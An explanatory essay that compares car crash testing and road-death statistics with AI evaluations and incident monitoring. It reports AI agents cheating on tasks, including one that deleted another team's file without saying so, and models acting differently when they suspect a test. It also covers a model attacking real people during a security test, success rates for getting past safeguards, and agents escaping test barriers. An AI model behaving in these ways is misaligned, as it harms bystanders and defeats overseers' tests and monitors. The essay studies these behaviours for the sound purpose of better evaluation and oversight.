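Staggered releases and the other study designs that suit AI measure harm after people have started using a product, whereas crash tests come earlier. Engineers choose the speed and angle of an impact, change one part of the car at a time, and measure forces that nobody can measure at the roadside. AI developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, for similar reasons.

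### Laboratory crashes before the 1966 law

The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, which was separate from De Haven's project, crashed aircraft during the Second World War and then turned to cars. Its staff recorded each impact with electronic instruments and high-speed film cameras, and studied the film in slow motion. The insurer Liberty Mutual sponsored the laboratory's *Automobile Crash Safety Research* (1953). By then, Derwyn Severy and John Mathewson at the University of California, Los Angeles, were running cars into barriers and into each other with dummies inside.

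Researchers could not judge whether a person would have survived such a crash without knowing how much force a body can take. De Haven had inferred it from falls. John Paul Stapp, the Air Force physician whose 632-mile-per-hour ride Baker and Haddon cite, measured it on himself by riding a rocket-powered sled along a track until water brakes stopped it. He increased the deceleration over several years, and his last run, in December 1954, peaked at more than 40 *g*. It burst blood vessels in his eyes and temporarily blinded him.

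Stapp was a healthy man in a tight harness, so an elderly passenger would probably tolerate much less. Volunteers also have to stop before they get badly hurt. To find out where serious injury begins, researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces. A cadaver cannot have concussion, so the researchers looked for skull fractures. About four in five patients with a simple skull fracture also had concussion. In 1960 the group published a curve showing that heads could withstand a very high deceleration for a few thousandths of a second, but much less if it lasted longer.

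This work helps explain how officials could write standards within months of the 1966 act. A standard needs a limit that a manufacturer can check before selling the car, and such a limit can't be derived from death counts. Cornell's field data had shown that steering wheels injured drivers. The federal steering wheel standard, which took effect in 1968, turned this finding into a laboratory test in which a dummy torso hits the wheel at 15 miles per hour and the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds.

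| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory reports on its car crash tests |
| 1954 | Stapp makes his last sled run |
| 1960 | Wayne State researchers publish their head tolerance curve |
| 1966 | Congress passes the auto safety acts |
| 1968 | The first federal standards for all new cars take effect |
| 1973 | NHTSA adopts a detailed specification for a test dummy |
| 1979 | NHTSA begins to publish crash test results for individual models |
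| 1993 | NHTSA converts the results to star ratings |

The basic laboratory science therefore came before the law, while the standard dummy and the public ratings came after it.

### How a dummy produces a score

A crash test dummy has roughly the weight, shape and joints of a person, with sensors in its head and chest. It must also behave the same way every time. In 1972, a federal court rejected NHTSA's passive restraint rule because the dummy's specification was so loose that two laboratories could get different results from the same car. NHTSA adopted a tighter specification the next year.

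The sensors record deceleration, which engineers then have to convert into a risk of injury. Charles Gadd of General Motors fitted a formula to the Wayne State curve in 1966, and John Versace of Ford proposed a revision in 1971. NHTSA adopted a version called the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = the largest value of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *ā*^2.5

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of any interval during the crash, in seconds, and *ā* is the head's average deceleration over that interval, in *g*. If the head slows at a steady 100 *g* for a hundredth of a second, the score is 0.01 × 100^2.5 = 1,000, which was the federal limit for many years. If padding doubles the stopping time from the same speed, the head slows at 50 *g* for two-hundredths of a second, and the score falls by almost two-thirds, to 0.02 × 50^2.5, or about 354.

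A car could just meet the legal limits in a crash test and still leave its driver with a substantial risk of severe injury. NHTSA's original star ratings assumed that a Head Injury Criterion score of 1,000, the legal limit at the time, meant an 18 per cent chance of severe head injury. They assumed that a chest deceleration of 60 *g*, also a legal limit, meant a 20 per cent chance of severe chest injury. If the two risks are independent, a driver exactly at both limits would have a 0.82 × 0.80, or about 66 per cent, chance of avoiding both injuries. The remaining 34 per cent risk earned the car three stars, while five stars required a risk of 10 per cent or less.

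The ratings used a frontal crash into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the legally required test. They were meant to help buyers, and no car had to earn a minimum number of stars. Mashaw and Harfst describe how NHTSA later added some safety features to the rating programme that would also have suited a binding rule. They note that people in 1966 had assumed safety did not sell.

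### Campbell's problem

The Office of Technology Assessment held a workshop in January 1975 for its study of crash data. The study opens with a problem that B. J. Campbell of the University of North Carolina, who attended the workshop, had described. In laboratory crashes, researchers end up "knowing a great deal about the physics of the crash" but little about the injuries a real person would have suffered. In road crashes, they learn who lived and who died, but not the forces or stopping distances. Engineers need both kinds of information to design belts and padding.

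Researchers linked dummy readings to real injuries by using damage to the car as a measure of how violent the crash was. First, a laboratory crashes one model into a barrier at several speeds, measuring the depth of the dent and recording the dummy's readings each time. Investigators then measure the dents in cars of that model after real crashes and work out what barrier speed would have caused the same damage. Analysts count how many people were injured at each speed.

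Suppose a car hits a test barrier at 30 miles per hour, its front crumples by 18 inches, and the dummy's chest undergoes 45 *g*. Suppose investigators also find 200 belted drivers in real crashes whose cars crumpled by about 18 inches, and 20 of them have serious chest injuries. A reading of 45 *g* in this test would then correspond to a risk of about 10 per cent. By repeating this at other speeds, engineers can plot a curve and use it to estimate the risk in a car that nobody has driven yet.

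Each step can introduce errors. Investigators can misjudge the speed badly, as Ford's comparison with crash recorders had shown. About 1,800 cars carried recorders that logged acceleration in three directions throughout the impact, but researchers had not agreed how to calculate severity from the data. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the data were probably enough to determine how severe a crash was, "had a severity index been explicitly defined". It estimated that a severity reading cost about $133 per report with these recorders, compared with $20 for measuring the dents.

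NHTSA mostly used the cheaper method. From 1979 its investigators measured how badly a car was crushed, and a computer program calibrated on laboratory crashes used the measurements to estimate the change in speed. From the 1990s the electronics that trigger air bags could also record deceleration. This put crash recorders in ordinary cars two decades after Congress had refused to pay for 100,000 of them.

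### Do good ratings mean fewer deaths?

In 1994 Kahane tested NHTSA's crash test ratings against head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. Like the double-pair studies of seat belts, the study compared people in the same crash. Kahane also adjusted for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex. The driver of a car with a good crash test score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of an equally heavy car with a poor score.

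IIHS, the insurers' research institute, runs its own test, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. It reports that drivers of cars with its top rating are 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. IIHS was judging its own test, and people who buy highly rated cars may differ from other buyers. But the two organisations used different tests, and both found fewer deaths in the cars that scored well.

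The ratings predict less well outside the conditions of the test. A car that hits a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour loses 30 miles per hour regardless of its weight. If a 4,000-pound car and a 2,000-pound car collide head-on at 30 miles per hour each and stick together, the heavy one changes speed by 20 miles per hour and the light one by 40. The light car's driver may therefore be in much more danger, even though the car may have five stars. For this reason, NHTSA tells buyers not to compare frontal ratings between cars that differ greatly in weight.

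Manufacturers also design for the test. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a test of the driver's front corner and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough there for a top rating. Some companies had strengthened only the side that IIHS had been testing.

### What AI evaluations measure

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests repeat each version of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space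 on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The scores range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, and Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0 per cent was just outside that interval. The scores also depend on which scenarios are included. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. An agent that cheated occasionally in all 25 would score about the same but need a different remedy.

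The parts of this test correspond roughly to the parts of a crash test.

| Crash test | Cheating test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at a fixed speed | A scenario that gives the agent a chance to cheat | Real tasks may offer such chances more or less often |
| A dummy | The files and systems that the agent could damage | Experiments on human tolerance support the dummy's readings |
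| Sensors in the head and chest | A record of the agent's actions | The AI record is more complete |
| An estimated risk of severe injury | The share of runs with cheating | The AI score counts acts and not harm |

Of the parts of a crash test, the injury score has the weakest counterpart in AI evaluations. A dummy can measure the danger from many kinds of crash because mechanical energy causes the injury in all of them. Harms from AI have no such common cause. An evaluation that counts runs with cheating would count deleting a colleague's file and quietly altering a patient's dose as one run each, even though the altered dose could do far more harm.

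AI also has a version of Campbell's problem. Testers can see every instruction and action in an evaluation, but not the harm that would have followed in a real company or household. Field reports describe what users say they lost, but not how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. For example, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from public posts in which users describe agents misbehaving. A language model rated 121 of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 negligible. The collection's 6 per cent figure for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the job) is a share of complaints, so it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's scores, which are shares of test runs.

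The AI counterpart of impact speed might be a measure of how much damage an agent could have done. An agent that can only read files would score low, and one that can delete a hospital's records without approval would score high. Companies could calculate the measure from the permissions in their logs. But like the crash recorders of 1975, the logs are of limited use until people agree on the measure.

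Some claims about safety depend on much more than a test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

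The review was also less independent than a crash test. NHTSA and IIHS buy cars from dealers and crash them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Gray Swan is more like the crash laboratories because it runs the tests itself. It pays for its public tests, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

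### Where the comparison breaks down

Car companies sell much the same model for years, so enough deaths can accumulate to check its crash-test rating. AI companies replace their products much faster. The five newest model reports on Gray Swan's tracker are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Incidents typically take about four months to reach the public databases, and by then many users will have moved to a newer model. A validation study may therefore have to test whether a type of evaluation predicts harm across many models, because no single model will be in use long enough.

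Unlike the concrete barrier in a crash test, people can also adapt to the system being tested. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse has a 1.4 per cent chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attackers may do better because they learn from failures, or worse if they keep repeating a method that does not work. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

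Ordinary users adapt as well. Peltzman's argument about drivers could apply to people who trust an agent because it scored well. If an agent cheats half as often as the old one but its users give it three times as many tasks that they don't check, the number of times it cheats unnoticed rises by half.

Training can also improve a score without making the model safer, just as some carmakers strengthened only one side of their cars. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but a developer can still train on similar tasks. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

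The largest difference is that a model may detect the test. A government body that tests models before release found that they often identify a situation as a possible test, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider weakening of oversight. Cars have had one comparable scandal, in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution until it ended. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road, which revealed it more directly than any improvement to the official test would have.

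A model's measured cheating rate can fall just because it classifies more evaluation runs as tests. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and in 1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 60 per cent of evaluation runs as tests, its measured cheating rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 per cent. If the next version classifies 90 per cent of runs as tests and otherwise behaves identically, the rate falls to 1.9 per cent. Cheating appears to have dropped by more than half, but users who give both versions real work would see no improvement.

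A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so recognising that people are real might not make it behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

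Developers have begun to measure how often models suspect they are being tested, but that frequency alone does not show how large the resulting error in the test results is. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during behavioural tests and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The commentator cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic also acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

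### A study linking test scores to incidents

Kahane's study of head-on collisions is a good template for testing AI evaluations, because it compared two cars in the same crash. The AI equivalent is to give two models the same mix of work. Many coding tools let customers choose between models from several developers. With customers' consent, one of these tools could assign each new task at random to one of two models, so that differences between the people who prefer each model would not affect the result.

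The researchers would need to finalize the test scores and the case definition before the first task. They would also record the exact version of each model and discard any tasks done after a model was updated. Reviewers would look for incidents in a random sample of completed tasks without knowing which model did each one, and would grade the harm that occurred separately from the harm the agent could have done.

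The main question would be whether the model with the better test score in each pair causes fewer incidents. If the scores were worthless, the better scorer would still have fewer incidents in about half of the pairs. With ten pairs, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of this happening in eight or more. The pairs should come from as many developers as possible, because models from one company share much of their training and are likely to fail in similar ways. Researchers should also check the size of the differences, because a test that ranks models correctly could still exaggerate the gap between them.

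Such a study needs many tasks. Suppose one model causes 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks and the other 3. With *n* tasks each, the expected difference in incidents is 0.001*n*, and its standard error is about the square root of 0.005*n*. The expected difference is twice its standard error at 20,000 tasks per model. If the incidents were a hundred times rarer, each model would need 2 million tasks. The study could therefore test whether scores predict common, minor incidents long before it could test whether they predict severe ones.

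Software can do the first reading of large sets of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after its models reached outside systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. People would still have to check a sample of the unflagged records, because the second review covers only what the first scan flags.

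Gray Swan publishes scores without incident rates, and Reward Hacking in the Wild reports incidents without usage figures, so neither shows whether better scores go with lower incident rates. OpenAI came closer in 2025, when it published test results for ChatGPT's replies about self-harm alongside an estimate of how often replies fell short in live conversations. Both measures improved, but neither counted injuries. A developer could make a fuller comparison from its own logs without disclosing it, so outsiders cannot rule out that one already has. A regulator that relies on evaluation scores should ask each developer whether it has made this comparison and request the results.

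## Harms that incident data would miss

Researchers can compare test scores with incident rates only for harms that happen fairly often and that somebody notices. Some of the worst harms from AI may be rare, unnoticed, or both, and hiring more people to collect reports would not add these harms to the data.

### Rare catastrophes and the rule of three

Suppose a system has run *n* times without a disaster, and someone wants to know how high its true risk could still be. If the chance of disaster in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst can rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

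(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If testers hold 3,000 realistic conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous reply, they can say with 95 per cent confidence, using what statisticians call the rule of three, that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 produces one. But if the public then has 10 million conversations a month, up to 10,000 of them could still produce a dangerous reply.

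Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate the frequency of these side effects as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the trials, rather than from the rate of voluntary reports. This estimate can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

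The rule also implies that, at today's death rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is less deadly than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a distance of about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

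That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving it.

"95 per cent confidence" here means that cars with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the cars are safe.

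Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly RAND's number, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a fast-moving car hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in one of the other stationary vehicles died. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* mentions a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and died after another car hit the motorcycle. Waymo was apparently not at fault in either case.

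If these were the only two deaths and both count, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human average. This test is harsh because the human average counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. An analyst could instead count only deaths that the car caused, but would then have to remove blameless drivers from the human figure too.

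### When a clean record stops being evidence

RAND's calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same car. Zhao and colleagues point out that this suits a vehicle that doesn't change, driven in statistically constant conditions, but companies update driverless cars all the time. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer makes the same point about Waymo in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. If a company had driven 270 million miles without a death, spread evenly over ten versions, the newest version would have only 27 million miles. The upper limit on its death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

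The older miles seem worth some weight, since a new version usually resembles the last one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth in a simpler case, where the car stays the same and winter turns to summer. In its example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. After 200 summer driving scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this only to about 90 per cent.

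The researchers estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Their method is deliberately pessimistic, but the example involves only a change of season, and they leave software updates to future work. Retraining an AI model could change its behaviour far more than the shift from winter to summer changes road conditions.

Failures can also happen together rather than independently. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe groups of robotaxis that stopped in the street at the same time, in one case reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network, and ask what would happen after an earthquake. Copies of an AI model share weaknesses, so a million safe conversations on ordinary days are weak evidence about a day when one fault affects every copy at once.

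Some disasters would leave regulators no chance to learn from the first event. NHTSA could order a recall after a defect had killed a few people, but an engineered pandemic would not leave a regulator time to collect cases. Several years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent, and if it were 10 per cent a year, the chance would still be about 35 per cent. A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so no record that people can study will ever include one.

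The best supplements are therefore evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reports of near misses, and explicit arguments about why a catastrophe cannot happen.

### Diffuse harms

Some harms consist of many small changes that nobody would report individually. Suppose 10,000 firms begin to use AI for junior work, and each hires nine trainees a year instead of ten. Nobody loses a job and journalists have nothing to report, but 10,000 fewer people get trainee work each year. Public knowledge could decline in the same way if AI gave millions of people slightly wrong answers, each too trivial to complain about. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, news databases contain too few of these slow, widespread harms and too many sudden, dramatic ones.

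Car statistics also missed harms that didn't involve a crash. The federal census of fatal crashes leaves out people who die of heart or lung disease after years of breathing exhaust. Lead in petrol harmed children's brains without any event for police to record. A national health survey that took blood samples from 1976 to 1980 found that average blood lead levels fell by more than a third, closely following a fall in the amount of lead in petrol.

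Repeated population surveys are the best supplement to incident data for AI too. Suppose an agency asks 2,000 randomly chosen adults the same factual questions about health every year, and about half of them answer correctly. The standard error would be 1.1 percentage points for each year's result and 1.6 for the change between two years, so a fall of more than about 3 points would probably be real. To find out whether AI caused it, the agency would have to compare groups with different exposure to AI. Governments already run large employment surveys, and could add questions about how much each employer uses AI.

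Surveys can easily miss rare harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 people will probably not include any victims. If the survey finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 in 2,000 for the rate of harm, which would be 300,000 people in a country of 200 million adults.

### Harm to people outside the system

The Cornell data left out most injured pedestrians. The national census of deaths includes pedestrians, but driverless cars can harm people without hitting anything. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services first listed 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the count to 74. Eleven of those were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Nobody has definitively shown that the resulting delays hurt anyone. But a car that stops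 because it cannot handle a situation lowers its own risk of crashing and may increase the danger to someone waiting for an ambulance.

Waymo leaves a crash out of its comparison with human drivers if nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out untouched vehicles. This keeps the comparison fair, but it misses crashes caused by an untouched car, whether a robotaxi or a human was driving. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars swerved into each other, the comparison would not count that crash against the robotaxi.

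A safer car can make travel more dangerous if it replaces a safer way to travel. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis may attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If a robotaxi has 20 per cent of a human-driven car's risk per mile and a bus has 5 per cent, someone who switches from the bus to the robotaxi faces four times the risk per mile, even though the robotaxi's own statistics look excellent.

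The best records of such harm come from the people it affects. The fire department could list blocked engines because its own crews were in them. Courts could log legal filings that cite cases an AI system invented, and schools could log fake images of pupils. To measure effects like people switching from buses, researchers need to ask travellers how they would otherwise have travelled.

### Delayed harms

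The census of crash deaths includes only deaths within 30 days of the crash, which is long enough to capture most of them. But if an AI tool overlooks a small tumour, the harm may not appear until three years later, when the hospital has replaced the software and nobody thinks to connect the harm to the old tool.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If 3,000 people use a companion chatbot for three months and none becomes seriously ill, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of about 1 in 1,000. But that limit covers only illnesses that appear within three months.

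The best supplement to incident data is to record exposure now and check outcomes later. A hospital that stores the software version with every scan can link its files to a cancer registry years afterwards. Storing the version takes little effort, but a missing record is often impossible to reconstruct later. Researchers have proposed cohort studies of teenagers and chatbots, which would have to run for many years to catch effects on education or adult relationships.

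### Victims who do not know and attackers who do not tell

A count of zero is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a burglary survey. If 99 per cent of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10 per cent answer, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence that burglaries are rare.

The rule of three can account for underreporting. If people notice and report only a share *d* of harmful events, *n* decisions count as about *nd* decisions with perfect reporting, so the upper limit on the rate of harm becomes 3/(*nd*). Suppose a hiring system makes a million decisions and nobody complains of discrimination. If every victim would complain, the upper limit is about 3 cases. If only 1 victim in 100 would recognise the discrimination and complain, the limit is about 300. If no victim could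 recognise it, *d* is zero and the lack of complaints sets no limit.

Rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them, let alone how it ranked the others, so surveying them would reveal little. An auditor could instead submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. If 200 of 1,000 applications with one kind of name led to interviews, compared with 150 of 1,000 with the other, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

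Surveys work better when victims noticed the harm but not the AI. *A pragmatic classification framework* suggests combining census figures with survey results to estimate how many people fraudsters have approached with cloned voices. If a country had 10 million people over 65, and 4 per cent of them said that a caller had posed as a relative in trouble, about 400,000 would have received such a call. The survey should ask about the call rather than AI, because most victims could only guess whether the voice was artificial. Researchers would then need a second source, such as recordings that banks or telephone companies hold, to find out what share of the voices were artificial.

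People who deliberately misuse AI report neither their successes nor their failures, and the ones who get caught may be the least skilled. The best supplement to incident reports is for developers to search their own logs and measure how much misuse they miss. Suppose testers plant 200 staged attempts at misuse and the company's monitor detects 150, so the detection rate *d* is about 0.75. If the monitor finds no real attempts in 10 million conversations, the upper limit is 3 in 7.5 million, or four attempts in the 10 million conversations. The true number could still be higher, because determined attackers hide their intentions better than testers do. The logs also do not cover people who run freely available models on their own computers. For those models, evaluating dangerous capabilities before release is more useful than any count afterwards.

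### Conduct that a company or a model conceals

Companies have reasons to keep incidents out of the data. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first reports and also tried to portray it as an unforeseeable freak event. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

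Whistleblowers are the best supplement to incident data because when a company hides something, at least one person knows about it. A General Motors engineer, for example, could have told NHTSA about the stalling engines years before the recall. But employees see only part of a company, and some have grievances, so an agency needs technical staff who can check their reports. It also has to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Even then, the agency couldn't use the number of whistleblowers to measure how often companies conceal harm, because that number would depend on how safe people feel about speaking up.

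If a model conceals its behaviour from everyone, no one may be able to report it. A model that disables a safeguard and deletes the evidence leaves the same record as one that behaved well. Tamper-resistant logs reduce this risk. Companies can also stage events whose outcome they already know and check whether the model reports them truthfully, but a model that detects the staging may report truthfully only during tests.

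### Do near misses predict disasters?

California recently acted on dangerous driving that had hurt nobody. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to drive around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Sataua.

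Waymo's favourable crash record could not have answered the question, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Waymo had also changed its cars after similar incidents in May, so the later incidents were evidence that the changes had not worked.

Counting minor events can also provide data much sooner than counting deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggests counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes from being fatal when cars drive themselves. Bishop reads RAND's graph as showing that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year.

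Small events may have different causes from large ones. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. We may learn little from such collisions about crashes at 60 miles per hour. Trends can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the software. Fewer disengagements could mean the car has improved, or that its safety drivers have begun to trust it too much.

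Waymo's own figures allow a partial check of whether minor crashes predict serious ones. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, of which about 58, or 5.7 per cent, would have been serious or fatal. Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries. At the same percentage, about 10 of them would have been serious or fatal, but only 3 were. Predicting from minor crashes was therefore right that serious ones would be less common, but underestimated the improvement. The same method would make a system that fails rarely but badly look safer than it is.

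Near misses are more informative when analysts use them to study the steps leading to a disaster instead of simply adding them up. Suppose AI agents try to leave their test environment 100 times a year. The first barrier fails in 1 attempt in 10, and the second fails in 1 of every 20 cases that reach it. The expected number of escapes is then

100 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.5 a year.

A company could estimate the first two numbers from near misses within months, long before it had enough escapes to count. It would need staged tests for the second barrier, because only ten attempts a year reach it. The calculation would be badly wrong if analysts assumed the barriers were independent when one flaw could defeat both. In the worst case, all ten attempts that got past the first barrier would succeed. Investigators should therefore record which barriers failed in each near miss and why, and look for causes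 shared by several barriers.

Incident data doesn't help with a disaster that has no near misses. A model might behave well until it had the opportunity to cause great harm, and then succeed on its first attempt.

### Expert judgement and safety arguments

Experts can estimate the risk of events that have never happened, but they get little feedback on how accurate their estimates are. Suppose five specialists put the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe at between 0.01 and 5 per cent. The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, so under the rules of *A pragmatic classification framework* an analyst should decline to give a figure. The framework treats this as a finding because it shows that nobody knows the risk even roughly. Publishing the range with each expert's reasons can still be useful. If the disagreement depends on whether one safeguard works, for example, someone can test that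 safeguard.

A safety case is a more demanding form of expert judgement. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman and Widen quote, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer has to write down each claim, such as "the model cannot reach the internet during tests", and give evidence for it. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest claim before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's risk report works similarly.

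Evidence about a system's design can also reduce the testing it needs. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that combines such evidence with road tests while making the most pessimistic assumptions that fit an assessor's beliefs. Suppose an assessor judges, before any road test, that there is a probability *θ* that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, a car that misses this target is barely more dangerous than a human driver, which makes it hard to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then at least about

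*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*) × e^(−*pn*)),

where *p* is the human death rate per mile. With *θ* at 90 per cent, the assessor needs about 69 million miles to reach 95 per cent. With *θ* at 50 per cent, the figure is about 273 million, so the design evidence saves almost nothing compared with RAND's calculation.

The result therefore depends on whether the assessor's initial 90 per cent is justified, and a developer that wants to release a product has a reason to set it high. Scope is also a problem, because UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen note, lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means. The older car standard ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people and considers only hazards from malfunctions, so a safety case could easily leave out a blocked ambulance. An independent reviewer should be able to add hazards as well as check the evidence for those already listed.

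The table shows what each source can detect. "Yes" means it can reveal harm that has occurred, "partly" means it will reveal some of that harm, and "warns" means it can identify the danger in advance. The audits include staged tests and evaluations.

| Type of harm | Incident reports | Population surveys | Audits | Near-miss and hazard reports | Expert judgement | Safety arguments | Whistle-blowers |
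|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | Too late | No | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns |
| Diffuse harm | No | Yes | No | No | Warns | No | No |
| Harm to people outside the system | Partly | Partly | No | Warns | Warns | Only if in scope | No |
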